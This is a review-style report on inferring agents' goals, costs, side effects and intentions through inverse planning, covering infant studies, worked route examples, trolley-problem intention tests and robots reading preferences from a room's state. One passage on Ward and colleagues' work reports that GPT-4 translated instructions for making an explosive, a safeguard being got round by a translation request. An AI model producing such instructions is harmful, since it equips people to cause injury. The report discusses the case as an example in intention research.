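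U = −H − α|M|

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of how undecided it is, |M| is the number of mental states in the model and α is a small penalty for each. If the score is too low, the system adds whichever mental state raises it most. If that isn't enough, it takes in an earlier moment of the story.

In one story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses, and a monkey then damages them while she is unaware. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. The first model contains only the state of the roses, what Kavya observes and what she believes, and it gives both answers a probability of 50%. The system then adds her goal and her action. She is arranging those roses into an anniversary bouquet, which would make little sense if she knew about the damage.

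On five sets of test questions, *AutoToM* averaged 80.9%, while GPT-4o, the language model it was built on, averaged 63.4% when answering directly. Models that Zhang and colleagues had specified by hand averaged 82.7%. The gain over GPT-4o was much larger on some sets than others. On a set with long accounts of people searching for things at home, the score rose from 44% to 75.5%. On a set of short stories like Kavya's, it rose only from 82.4% to 86.9%, and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 86.3% on its own. In the version published later that year, Zhang and colleagues report that the system also outperformed large reasoning models. Language models have improved a great deal since, so the advantage may now be smaller.

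The score U rewards certainty but has no term for accuracy, so if the language model's estimate of an action's likelihood is wrong, the system may stop at a model that is confident and wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar, and that the system sometimes overlooks a relevant mental state. The system also has no explicit planner. Its prediction of whether Kavya would use up her only key too early depends on what the language model has learned about how people behave, and there is no search budget for an observer to inspect or adjust.

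## How do efficiency, side effects and reliability enter the inference?

Most of the observers so far use an agent's costs to infer where it is going, but costs also show how much the agent wants to get there. Someone who climbs a wall for an apple probably wants it more than someone who picks one up from the grass. Infants seem to draw this kind of conclusion before they can walk.

In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed 24 infants animations in which a character set off toward one of two others. Each time, a barrier fell in its way, and it either jumped over or turned back. It jumped a low barrier but not a medium one to reach one target, and a medium barrier but not a tall one to reach the other. The barriers were then removed, and the character, standing between the two targets, went to one of them.

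Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. On average they looked for 28.4 seconds when the character chose the target for which it had jumped only the low barrier, and for 21.8 seconds when it chose the other. If jumping the three barriers takes 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, the character's jumps and refusals together put the reward of one target between 1 and 2 and that of the other between 2 and 3. Without the refusals, the jumps would have shown only that the rewards were at least 1 and at least 2, so either could be larger.

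A higher barrier also means a longer and faster jump, so the infants might have been responding to the movement rather than the effort. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with ramps of different steepness (30.9 seconds against 27.1) and gaps of different width (23.1 against 17.5). They predicted the direction of the difference in these two experiments, but not in the barrier experiment. Since no single feature of the movement explains all three results, they conclude that infants have an abstract idea of cost.

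They leave open whether this idea includes risk or the mental effort of planning. The gap experiment can't settle the question, because a wider gap is both harder to jump and easier to fall into.

### The naïve utility calculus

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people of all ages interpret one another with the same simple theory, which is that agents choose the plan with the highest

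U = R − C

where R is the reward of the outcome and C is the cost of the actions. Their formal version adds the Boltzmann rule, so the imagined agent sometimes picks a worse plan, and uses Bayes' rule to infer rewards and costs together. It is a theory of how people *think* others decide. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues accept that real decisions often depart from it.

An agent acts only if R is greater than C, which makes some choices much more informative than others:

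| | Cheap action | Costly action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does it | The reward could be small or large | The reward must be large |
| Agent refuses | The reward must be small | The reward could be small or large |

Children seem to follow this logic. In one experiment, five-year-olds saw a puppet choose crackers when crackers and cookies were equally close, and cookies when the cookies were closer. The children said that the puppet preferred crackers, although it had chosen each snack once. In another experiment, one puppet liked crackers better than cookies and a second liked both equally. Both puppets took cookies from a low box rather than crackers from a high one. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

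*The naïve utility calculus* tested adults on scenes with several sources of cost and reward. A model that jointly inferred costs and rewards matched their judgments better than models that inferred only a goal.

One weakness is that the same behaviour can have several explanations. A person who takes the long way home may dislike something about the short way, or may simply enjoy walking. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge this. They suggest that people start by assuming that actions are undesirable in themselves and outcomes are rewarding, and consider other explanations only when this assumption fails. This is a reasonable default, but it is part of the observer's prior rather than something inferred from the behaviour.

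Machines can also learn to predict behaviour without an explicit theory of cost and reward. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) turned several infant experiments, including the one with barriers, ramps and gaps, into a test for computer models. A neural network did reasonably well on scenes like those it had trained on but had trouble with new physical situations. An inverse-planning model generalised better, though it had the advantage of a built-in simulation of objects and physics.

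### Falling into a trench

An agent may avoid an action because of the effort it takes or because of what would happen if it failed. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) separated these two reasons by varying the depth of a trench but not its width. Jumping a deeper trench takes the same effort and is equally likely to succeed, but a fall would be worse.

The experiment followed the design of the barrier study, with 32 infants aged 13 months. They looked for 24.6 seconds when the agent chose the target for which it had accepted less danger, and for 21.5 seconds when it chose the other. So they seem to have inferred which target the agent preferred from the risk of falling it had accepted for each, even though it never fell. A group of 10-month-olds did not clearly look longer at either choice. The difference between the two ages was not statistically significant, so the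 evidence that the ability develops around the first birthday comes mainly from related experiments on whether infants expect agents to avoid danger.

Older participants did surprisingly badly at a similar inference. In *What Could Go Wrong*, Gjata, Ullman and colleagues (2022) asked 108 adults and a group of six- and seven-year-olds to rate how much an agent liked an object that it had jumped a trench to get. Adults gave higher ratings when the trench was deeper, but depth affected their ratings less than it affected their predictions of the agent's choices. The children's ratings did not vary with depth, even though the children expected the agent to prefer shallow trenches and to accept deeper ones for things it liked more.

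A difference between the tasks is a more likely explanation than children losing an ability they had at 13 months. The infants saw the agent refuse some jumps and only had to expect one of two choices. The children saw one successful jump at a time and had to give a numerical rating of the agent's liking. By the logic of the table above, a jump over a shallow trench is compatible with any degree of liking, so no single rating is correct.

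*Dangerous Ground* offers two ways to add danger to the naïve utility calculus. One subtracts a separate penalty:

U = R − C − D

where D is the danger of the action, treated as a property of the action itself. The other considers every state the action could lead to, multiplies the reward of each by its probability, adds up the results and then subtracts the cost:

U = Σ P(state | action) × R(state) − C

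Under this second formula, a deep trench is bad because the agent could end up lying injured at the bottom, a state with a large negative reward. The experiments can't show which formula infants use. But keeping both ideas helps an observer work out what an agent cares about, because some harms are certain and others happen only if the plan fails.

### Three routes to a gate

A utility function with room for time, damage and the chance of failure is

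U = V·p − c·t − w·d

where V is the value of the goal, p is the probability that the plan succeeds, t is the time it takes and d is the damage it does. The weights c and w set how much the agent minds each unit of time and damage.

The term V·p is the second formula from *Dangerous Ground* with only two possible states. The agent either reaches the goal, which is worth V, or fails, which is worth nothing. The term w·d works like the separate penalty D, except that here the damage happens even if the plan succeeds. To model a dangerous trench, the formula would need another term for how bad failure is. The formula also assumes that a 50% chance of the goal is worth exactly half the goal, which isn't true for agents that seek or avoid risk, and that the damage is a side effect rather than something the agent intended.

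Now suppose that a walker wants to get to a gate. The quickest dependable route crosses a flowerbed, a path goes around it, and an old footbridge is quicker than either but is impassable one time in five. With c = 1 and time in minutes:

| Route | t | p | d | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowerbed shortcut | 4 | 1 | 1 | V − 4 − w |
| Path around | 6 | 1 | 0 | V − 6 |
| Old footbridge | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8V − 3 |

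Setting c to 1 means V and w are also measured in minutes. A walker with w = 3 would spend up to three extra minutes to spare the flowers, and a walker with w = 0 doesn't care about them.

The observer knows that V is either 10 or 20 and that w is either 0 or 3, and considers all four combinations equally likely. If the walker is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, it chooses each route with these probabilities:

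| Walker | Flowerbed | Path around | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = 10, w = 0 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |
| V = 10, w = 3 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| V = 20, w = 0 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| V = 20, w = 3 | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 |

The walker takes the path around. The four probabilities in that column add up to 1.025, and those for w = 3 add up to 0.821, so the posterior probability that the walker cares about the flowers is 0.821/1.025 = 0.80. The same calculation gives V = 20 a probability of 0.67. This single choice has raised both probabilities from 0.5.

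It did so because the walker turned down two alternatives for different reasons. Compared with the flowerbed, the path around costs two more minutes and saves w, and V cancels out because both routes are certain to reach the gate. Compared with the footbridge, it costs three more minutes and saves a one-in-five chance of losing V, and w cancels out because neither route damages anything. The path around is therefore the best route only if w is more than 2 and V is more than 15. For any V and w, its probability is

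P(path around) = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − w) + exp(3 − 0.2V))

with one term for each rejected route.

Removing a route shows what it contributed to the inference. Without the footbridge, the choice raises the probability of w = 3 to 0.86 and leaves that of V = 20 at 0.5. Without the flowerbed, it raises the probability of V = 20 to 0.73 and leaves that of w = 3 at 0.5. With all three routes available, the observer learns about both w and V, but a little less about each than from the two-route choice that informs it.

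The two answers are also no longer independent. If the observer learns that V is 10, the probability of w = 3 falls from 0.80 to 0.73, even though V has nothing to do with flowers. When V is only 10, the footbridge is an attractive route, so the walker's choice of the path was probably partly a random error, and a random error is weaker evidence of what the walker minds.

An observer who considers only travel time would have to attribute this choice to noise or an errand. A walker who doesn't care about damage or reliability would find the path around the worst of the three routes and, with β = 1, would take it only 3.5% of the time.

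### Some people are just slow

The example assumes that c = 1, meaning that the observer already knows how much the walker minds losing time. But some people walk briskly by the shortest route and others wander, so a detour that would be unusual for one person is normal for another.

*Beyond rationality* (Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger, 2020) found that people allow for such differences. In the first experiment, people quickly learned an agent's personal quirks of movement and discounted them when interpreting what it was doing. In the second, people described the agent's behaviour in their own words. Whether they gave a superfluous movement a purpose depended on how efficient the agent was by its own standards, not on the path's objective efficiency.

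A low value of c is one way to put such a baseline into the utility function. Suppose the walker can only cross the flowerbed or take the path around it, but is known to be unhurried, with c = 0.25. The two extra minutes lower its utility by only 0.5, so it would often take the path even if it cared nothing for flowers. Seeing it take the path raises the probability of w = 3 to 0.71, compared with 0.86 for the walker with c = 1. To know that the walker is unhurried, the observer needs to have seen it somewhere else first, ideally on a route with nothing to avoid.

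Someone who sways from side to side may still be in a hurry, so a quirk does not always indicate a low c. In that case, the observer should subtract the time the person usually spends swaying from each route's time and leave the weight on time unchanged.

### When the walker doesn't look ahead

So far the walker has known the time, damage and reliability of every route before setting off, but a walker with a limited search budget may not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modeled such an agent with a search that favors states with a low sum of path cost and estimated remaining distance, and stops when its budget runs out. The following extension of their model is introduced in this report and has not been tested.

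Maximising V·p − c·t − w·d is the same as minimising c·t + w·d + V·(1 − p), because the two expressions differ only in sign and by the constant V. The path cost of a state s can therefore be

cost(s) = c·t(s) + w·d(s) + V·(1 − p(s))

where t(s) and d(s) are the time spent and damage done on the way to s, and p(s) is the probability of getting that far. Each of the observer's guesses would then contain values for V and w as well as a goal and a plan, and the observer would run the search with those values.

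Time and damage add up along a route, but the last term can't be summed bridge by bridge because probabilities multiply. Two footbridges like the one above would give p = 0.64 and an expected loss of 0.36V, not 0.4V, so the search has to track p for the whole route instead of adding a fixed penalty at each bridge.

A penalty in the path cost influences the agent only once its search has reached the flowers. Suppose the walker has w = 3, there is no footbridge, each minute is one step, and the flowers are on the third step of the shortcut. The walker's estimate of the remaining distance ignores the flowers. The estimated total cost is therefore 4 for the squares before the flowerbed, 6 for those along the path around, and 7 for the flowerbed (three steps, three for the damage and one step to go). The search examines the start of the shortcut first, then switches to the path and finds the gate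 after nine states.

If the search stops after three states, the walker takes the shortcut and reaches the edge of the flowerbed. Crossing now carries a penalty of 5 for two steps and the damage, while going back and taking the path carries a penalty of 8. Even with unlimited foresight from here, the walker's best option is to walk over flowers it would have avoided if it had planned longer at the start.

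An observer who assumes complete planning would take the trampling as strong evidence that the walker doesn't care. Allowing for short searches, an observer would lower the probability of w = 3 by less, and how much less depends on how common such searches are. With the budgets that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly used, only about one search in 65 would stop after two or three states, early enough to commit this walker to the flowerbed. In an open garden with many more squares to examine, a search would need a larger budget to find the way round, so such lapses would be more frequent.

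The later model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in which the agent chooses each action by the Boltzmann rule from its estimated path costs, would show the same effect. If the search has taken the flowers into account, the estimated total cost is 7 for the first step along the shortcut and 6 for the first step along the path, so with β = 1 the walker starts along the path with probability 0.731. If it has not, the estimates are 4 and 6 and the probability is 0.119, the same as for a walker with w = 0.

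### Has anyone inferred all of this at once?

A literature search found no method that infers an agent's weights on time, damage and failure together with the limits on its planning. Several methods infer some of these.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer what agents want and how long they think. In their example, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one but goes for the blue one when the orange one is harder to find, even though the route to the orange star is no longer than before. A limited search can explain this choice, but action noise can't, since the true values of the options have not changed.

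The observer can often try every possible budget without running the planner separately for each one. Many planning procedures improve their answer step by step and can stop at any time, so a single run up to the largest budget also produces the answer for every smaller one.

Jacob and colleagues tested this on simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each worth a different amount. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method recovered these planning depths almost perfectly, and it correctly predicted the agents' next moves in new situations 44% of the time, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. They suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from the inferred rewards. The agents followed the same model that the observer assumed, and there were only five rewards to infer, with no damage or unreliable routes. Adding more weights would presumably make the rewards even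 harder to recover.

A driver may be limited in how deeply they reason about other people, instead of in how far ahead they plan. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, infer drivers' reward functions together with how many rounds of "I think that you think" each driver uses. On real traffic data, their method explained behaviour better than one that decides in advance which driver leads and which follows. Their method assumes that a driver's level stays the same throughout a recording, and it doesn't limit how far ahead the driver plans.

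Route recommendation seems a natural place to learn how people weigh time against other things. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) infers preferences from a very large number of real journeys and improves the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The algorithm's planning horizon is adjustable, but this setting is used to trade accuracy against computing time, not to estimate how far ahead drivers think.

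The road-crossing study by Kim and colleagues probably comes closest. Its game rewarded people for making progress and finishing early and penalised collisions by severity, so both time and damage mattered. The method inferred a reward function along with a planning depth that varied from moment to moment, a kind of joint inference that Kim and colleagues describe as "underexplored". However, their reward function is a neural network that gives one number for each situation and action, so an observer cannot read off separate weights for time, damage and failure.

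## What do accepted and avoided side effects reveal?

A walker who crosses a flowerbed reaches the gate sooner and crushes some flowers. The walker may have foreseen both results but probably chose the route for only one of them. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, propose testing whether an agent intended a result by removing that result from the agent's decision and working out the best plan again. If the best plan changes, the agent intended the result; otherwise, it was a side effect.

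### The deletion test

The modeller first draws the decision as an *influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Rectangles stand for the agent's choices, circles for the states of the world that those choices affect, and diamonds for the utility the agent gets from those states. The test then has four steps:

1. Find the policy with the highest expected utility. Every departure from doing nothing has a small cost, so the agent never acts without a reason.
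2. Work out what the agent foresees. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use the single outcome for which utility times probability is highest, an optimistic forecast that leaves out backup plans.
3. Delete one or more nodes from the diagram and find the best policy again.
4. If the policy has changed, and deleting only some of those nodes would not have changed it, the agent intended the deleted nodes to turn out as foreseen.

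In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person. Throwing the switch has a utility of 5 for the five survivors and −1 for the death. If the agent gave no weight to the death, it would still throw the switch, so the death is a side effect. If the five people were not there, the agent would have no reason to throw the switch, so it intended to save them.

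In the loop version, the side track curves back to the main track, so the trolley will still reach the five people unless it hits the man on the loop and stops. The agent would still throw the switch if the collision didn't kill the man, because it would still save the five, but would have no reason to throw it if the trolley didn't hit him. The agent therefore intended the trolley to hit the man but did not intend to kill him. Earlier research found that people consider throwing the switch less permissible in the loop version, although the same number of people live and die. An intention to harm could explain the difference.

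In the loop version of the trolley problem, whether the agent counts as intending to kill depends on how finely the modeller divides up events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) that if one variable stands for both the collision and the death, deleting the death also deletes what stops the trolley, so the agent counts as intending to kill. They suggest that this coarser model suits an agent who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

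The test also has to cover the whole plan. Suppose there is one person on the main track, five on the side track, and a second switch that can send the trolley from the side track onto an empty one. The best policy is to throw both switches, so the agent's intention is to save everyone. Someone judging by the first switch alone might think the agent is aiming the trolley at five people.

### The deletion test in the garden

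Suppose the gate in the garden with three routes is worth V = 20. The table gives the utility of each route for two walkers, with and without the damage to the flowers.

| Walker | Flowerbed | Path around | Footbridge | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 15 | 14 | 13 | Flowerbed |
| w = 1, damage deleted | 16 | 14 | 13 | Flowerbed |
| w = 3 | 13 | 14 | 13 | Path around |
| w = 3, damage deleted | 16 | 14 | 13 | Flowerbed |

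The walker with w = 1 takes the shortcut and would still take it if it did no damage, so the damage is a side effect. This walker does care about the flowers. It would spend up to a minute to spare them, but the detour takes two. The walker with w = 3 goes around, but would walk through the flowerbed if that did no damage, so sparing the flowers is one of its aims.

If a walker always picks the best route, the choice between these two routes shows only whether w is below or above 2. This threshold depends on the length of the detour, so a walker who tramples flowers to avoid a ten-minute detour may care about them more than one who takes a two-minute detour to spare them.

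Sparing the flowers can count as an aim, depending on the alternatives, even though nobody walks to a gate for that purpose. In an example by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent can save George, save both Tom and Jim but ruin a new pair of shoes, or do nothing. The agent values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and any rescue subtracts 1, so saving George is worth 9 and saving Tom and Jim is worth 8.5. If the only alternative is doing nothing, the agent acts to save George, and the shoes don't affect its choice. If it could also save Tom and Jim, it acts partly to protect its shoes, because it would have saved both men had the shoes been safe.

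The same is true of the walker with w = 3. Sparing the flowers explains why it took the path rather than the shortcut, but not why it took the path rather than staying at home. An observer therefore needs to know which routes the walker considered.

Step 4 allows the modeller to delete several nodes at once because an agent may have more than one sufficient reason to act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who plants a bomb to kill two people and would have planted it to kill either one. Deleting one death doesn't change his plan, so the modeller has to delete both to show that he intended both. Similarly, a walker who enjoys trampling flowers (w = −3) would take the shortcut for the speed alone or for the trampling alone, so the shortcut stops being better than the path only when the modeller deletes both advantages.

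### Inferring intentions together with desires and norms

So far the modeller has known the agent's utilities, which an observer usually doesn't. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore combine the deletion test with Bayes' rule:

P(intention, desires, norm | action) ∝ P(desires, norm) × P(intention | desires, norm) × P(action | intention)

where the norm is a social rule that the agent follows, such as valuing all lives equally. The observer imagines many agents with different desires and norms, works out what each would do and why, and keeps those that would have acted as the real one did. The share of these agents with a particular intention is its posterior probability.

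Suppose an agent diverts a trolley from one stranger onto two others. An agent that wished nobody harm and valued all lives equally would have left the switch alone, so the action suggests that it wanted the two people dead. If the person on the main track is the agent's brother, the agent may instead be following a norm that loved ones matter more.

In the fitted model, the observer gives this norm a prior probability of 0.55 and assumes that those who follow it value a brother as much as 30 strangers. It gives a probability of 0.1 to an agent that wants to kill as many people as possible. Otherwise, it assigns each track a probability of 0.05 that the agent wants the people on it dead. With these numbers and no random variation, every agent that diverts the trolley from one stranger onto two wants those two dead. If the person on the main track is the agent's brother instead, the proportion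 falls to about one in six. If the brother is on the side track and two strangers are on the main one, throwing the switch suggests that the agent values all lives equally, but the chance that it wanted its brother dead is still about one in five.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the model with the judgments of 100 people recruited online. In the 11 set-ups, each track held either the agent's brother or one, two or five strangers, and at least one track held a single person. The agent always threw the switch. Participants said whether this was morally permissible, whether the agent did it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether the agent did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also rated which norm the agent believed in.

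The model's prediction of permissibility was a weighted average of two scores:

permissibility = 0.8 × (score for not intending harm) + 0.2 × (score for lives saved minus lives lost)

The model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with people's average answers. The model had five free parameters, but a version with three still reached 0.95. In every set-up, people were more likely to say that the agent acted in order to save than in order to kill. They were most likely to infer an intention to kill when the action saved no more people than it killed, or when the brother was on the side track.

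The model fits well, but all 11 set-ups used the plain side track. The evidence for its account of the loop version comes from earlier studies, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues left the two-switch layout for future experiments. The results therefore support the joint inference of desires, norms and intentions more directly than they support the deletion test as an account of means and ends.

The later paper *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) treats the weights a person puts on the welfare of relatives, group members and strangers as something a child can infer from a few of that person's choices. If the walker spares the flowers for the gardener's sake, the weight w could come from a similar weight on the gardener's welfare.

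### Guaranteeing the outcome another way

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by adding a guarantee instead of deleting a node. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were guaranteed the money without a fire. A guarantee that the car would be destroyed anyway would not change his decision, so he did not intend to destroy it.

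This wording also identifies which result the agent wanted. A robot surgeon operates on a patient who would certainly die without surgery, and the patient dies. Deleting the patient's fate would show that the surgeon cared about it, but not whether the surgeon preferred life or death. The surgeon would have no reason to operate if the patient were guaranteed to survive without surgery, but would still operate if the patient were guaranteed to die without it, so the surgeon intended the patient to survive.

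A second version of the definition doesn't require knowing the agent's utilities. The observer makes the outcome the same whatever the agent does, then watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. In the garden, someone could lay a boardwalk over the flowerbed so that nobody can trample it. If a walker who used to go around now takes the shortcut, sparing the flowers was one of the walker's aims.

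Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every such change and keeps its original plan only when that plan is still strictly better. A boundedly rational agent may not meet the first condition. If the walker still goes around, it may have had another reason to, or it may not have noticed the boardwalk or even known about the shortcut.

Ward and colleagues apply this version to a program that learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A program trained with coins in many places did change its route.

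The observer also has to fix the outcome without changing anything else. Ward and colleagues give an example where this fails. The language model GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, the added sentence made the request look more suspicious.

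### Presuming good intentions

Behaviour often cannot show whether an agent wanted the damage it did. In the garden with V = 20 and β = 1, a walker who doesn't care about flowers crosses the flowerbed with probability 0.844, and a walker who enjoys trampling them (w = −3) crosses with probability 0.991. Seeing someone cross therefore multiplies the odds of malice relative to indifference by only 1.17, so an observer's conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. An observer who gave malice a 5% chance beforehand would now give it 5.8%.

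*Presumed Innocent?* (Levine, Mikhail and Leslie, 2018) found that people have a strong prior of this kind. When an action has both a good and a bad effect, they assume the agent intended the good one. In the first experiment, adults read about a man who throws a switch, saving five people and killing one. Some were told nothing about his intention, some were told he wanted to save the five, and some were told he wanted to kill the one. Participants then chose one of two reasons for his action. The second experiment swapped the numbers, so the man saved one person and killed five. The table gives the percentage of people who said he acted in order to save.

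| | No information | Told he wanted to save | Told he wanted to kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves five, kills one | 98.3% | 98.1% | 32.7% |
| Saves one, kills five | 94.7% | 98.0% | 17.5% |

The second row is more informative. Someone with no prior about the man's motives should become suspicious when he kills five people to save one, since a person who wanted to save as many lives as possible would have done nothing. Participants still assumed that he meant well, but with no information about his intention, only 29.8% considered the action permissible, compared with 71.7% when he saved five.

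The presumption may be weaker than these percentages suggest, because participants could give only one reason. In the experiment by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, people answered separate questions about the agent's intentions to save and to kill. They still inferred an intention to save more often than an intention to kill. But they inferred an intention to kill more often when the action killed at least as many people as it saved, a difference that a forced choice would have hidden.

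Young children are less charitable. In the third experiment, preschoolers heard about a girl who puts up a gate to stop a squirrel from eating five children's cookies, so the squirrel eats another child's cookie instead. When the story did not mention her intention, 66% said she had not made that child sad on purpose, compared with 60% when it gave her a good intention and 14% when it gave her a bad one.

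### Does the Knobe effect count against the test?

Joshua Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is bad than when it is good. In his story, the chairman of a company hears that a new program will increase profits and also harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment, only the profit, and starts the program. Of the people who read this, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the program would help the environment instead, and the chairman cared just as little, only 23% said he helped it intentionally.

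The deletion test classifies the environmental effect as a side effect in both stories, because the chairman would start the program whether or not it affected the environment. If the test is meant to predict when people will call a result intentional, its prediction is wrong for the harm.

One reply is that "intentionally" has more than one meaning. Levine and colleagues distinguish acting voluntarily (not by accident) from acting in order to reach a goal. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues accept that an agent can bring about foreseen results "intentionally" without intending them, and Ward and colleagues define the intention with which someone acts, which they distinguish from intentional action. The chairman harmed the environment knowingly and voluntarily, but he did not start the program in order to harm it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked their participants questions phrased with "in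 order to", which fits what the test is meant to measure.

This reply defends the test but does not explain Knobe's result. When the chairman helped the environment, he also did so knowingly and voluntarily, but most people said he had not done so intentionally. Some judgment about good and bad therefore seems to affect even the broader meaning of "intentionally", and the deletion test does not represent that judgment.

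Inverse planning offers part of an explanation. Starting the harmful program shows that the chairman doesn't care enough about the environment to refuse. Starting the helpful program reveals nothing about his concern for the environment, since people would do it whether or not they cared. Observers may be more willing to say "intentionally" when an action reveals what the agent is willing to accept. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the chairman says outright in both stories that he doesn't care, which leaves readers nothing to infer about his attitude.

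Knobe's result would be stronger evidence against the test if most people said that the chairman started the program *in order to* harm the environment. Given the actual result, an observer who hears that someone did damage intentionally should not conclude that the person wanted the damage. Someone who wanted it would give something up to get it, and the chairman would presumably not give up any profit to do more harm.

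### Preferences in the state of a room

Observers can learn from damage that didn't happen, even if they never saw anyone act. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) describes a robot that enters a room where Alice has been going about her business. A fragile vase in the middle of the room is still intact. Alice tells the robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase. The robot can still infer that she wants the vase intact, because she would probably have broken it already if she didn't care about it.

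Their method assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational and that her reward is a weighted sum of features of the room, such as the number of broken vases. If θ stands for the weights and s₀ for the state in which the robot finds the room, then

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past, s₀ | θ)

where the sum runs over every sequence of states and actions that could have led to s₀ in a given number of steps. The method searches for the weights that make the observed state most probable, with a prior that favors small weights. In the vase room, it infers a negative weight for broken vases, and the robot walks around the vase. It also infers a small positive weight for standing on carpets. Alice probably didn't care about carpets, but most of the routes that fit the evidence happened to cross them.

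For a smaller example, suppose an observer arrives in the garden after the walker has gone to the gate once and sees that the flowerbed is intact. The observer knows that V = 20 and considers w = 0 and w = 3 equally likely. With β = 1, the probability of an intact flowerbed is 0.788 if w = 3 and 0.156 if w = 0, which raises the probability of w = 3 to 0.83. Watching the walker take the path around would have given the same result. Because w affects only how attractive it is to cross the flowerbed, the walker's choice among the other routes gives no further information about w.

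### When does an intact vase show care?

An intact vase is evidence of care only if someone who didn't care would probably have broken it. If q is the probability that the person's movements would have broken the vase, seeing it intact multiplies the odds that the person cares by

(1 − q if they care) / (1 − q if they don't care)

In the garden, this factor is 0.788/0.156, or about 5. After three trips that leave the flowerbed intact, it is about 128, and the probability of w = 3 rises to 0.99. If the observer thinks there is an even chance that the walker never came at all, the probability rises only to 0.61. If the walker always comes from a direction in which the flowerbed is far out of the way, q is close to zero whether or not the walker cares, and the observer learns almost nothing from an intact flowerbed.

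Shah and colleagues test this last case with a vase that is far from Alice's shortest route but on the robot's. When the robot knows where Alice started, it infers a weight close to zero for broken vases and walks into the vase. When it does not know, it has to consider every possible starting place, including some from which the shortest route would have broken the vase, so it infers that she cares about the vase and avoids it. Knowing less makes the robot behave better but does not improve its inference, because the real Alice had no reason to go near the vase and its being intact was not evidence that she cared.

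The robot's inferences also depend on how long it assumes Alice has been in the room. If it overestimates this time, it becomes more confident that she wanted the vase intact, since the vase seems to have survived longer. It can also underestimate how much she cared about her goal. In another test, Alice has put two apples in a basket. If the robot assumes this took her 100 steps, it concludes that she can't have wanted apples very much.

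A simpler way to stop a robot from breaking vases is to penalise every change to the room, or every change that makes some states harder to reach. Both rules protect the distant vase, which the inference from Alice's behaviour does not, but they also penalise wanted changes. In one test, a toy train needs batteries to keep running, and the room has fewer batteries than it had at first. Shah and colleagues' method infers that Alice was willing to use them up, so the robot puts one in the train. Robots that follow either of the simpler rules do this only if their instructions reward keeping the train running. However, Shah and colleagues' method can barely distinguish whether Alice wanted the train to run or wanted to get rid of batteries.

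Shah and colleagues ran all these tests in small grid worlds, with hand-chosen features and a robot that knew exactly how each world worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses learned models to reconstruct the past instead of checking every possible past, and reproduces a simulated robot's skill from a single state. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats a room with an untrodden carpet as though people had chosen that state from all the states the room could be in, without modeling the past. This is simpler, but it ignores whether anyone had a reason to cross the carpet.

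People can also care about things they have done nothing to preserve. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people very much want but did not put there. Their method would not infer this preference.

### Inferring what a demonstrator refuses to do

Some agents refuse to do certain things rather than weigh the damage against the time saved. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers such limits from behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls them "the implicit constraints that expert agents adhere to". The observer already has the reward function, which ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would have to infer, and needs to find only the constraints (*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

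*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) assumes that an unconstrained agent chooses among whole routes by the Boltzmann rule. A constraint removes some routes and makes each remaining one more probable. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the routes with the highest total probability for an unconstrained agent, while allowing every route the agent actually took.

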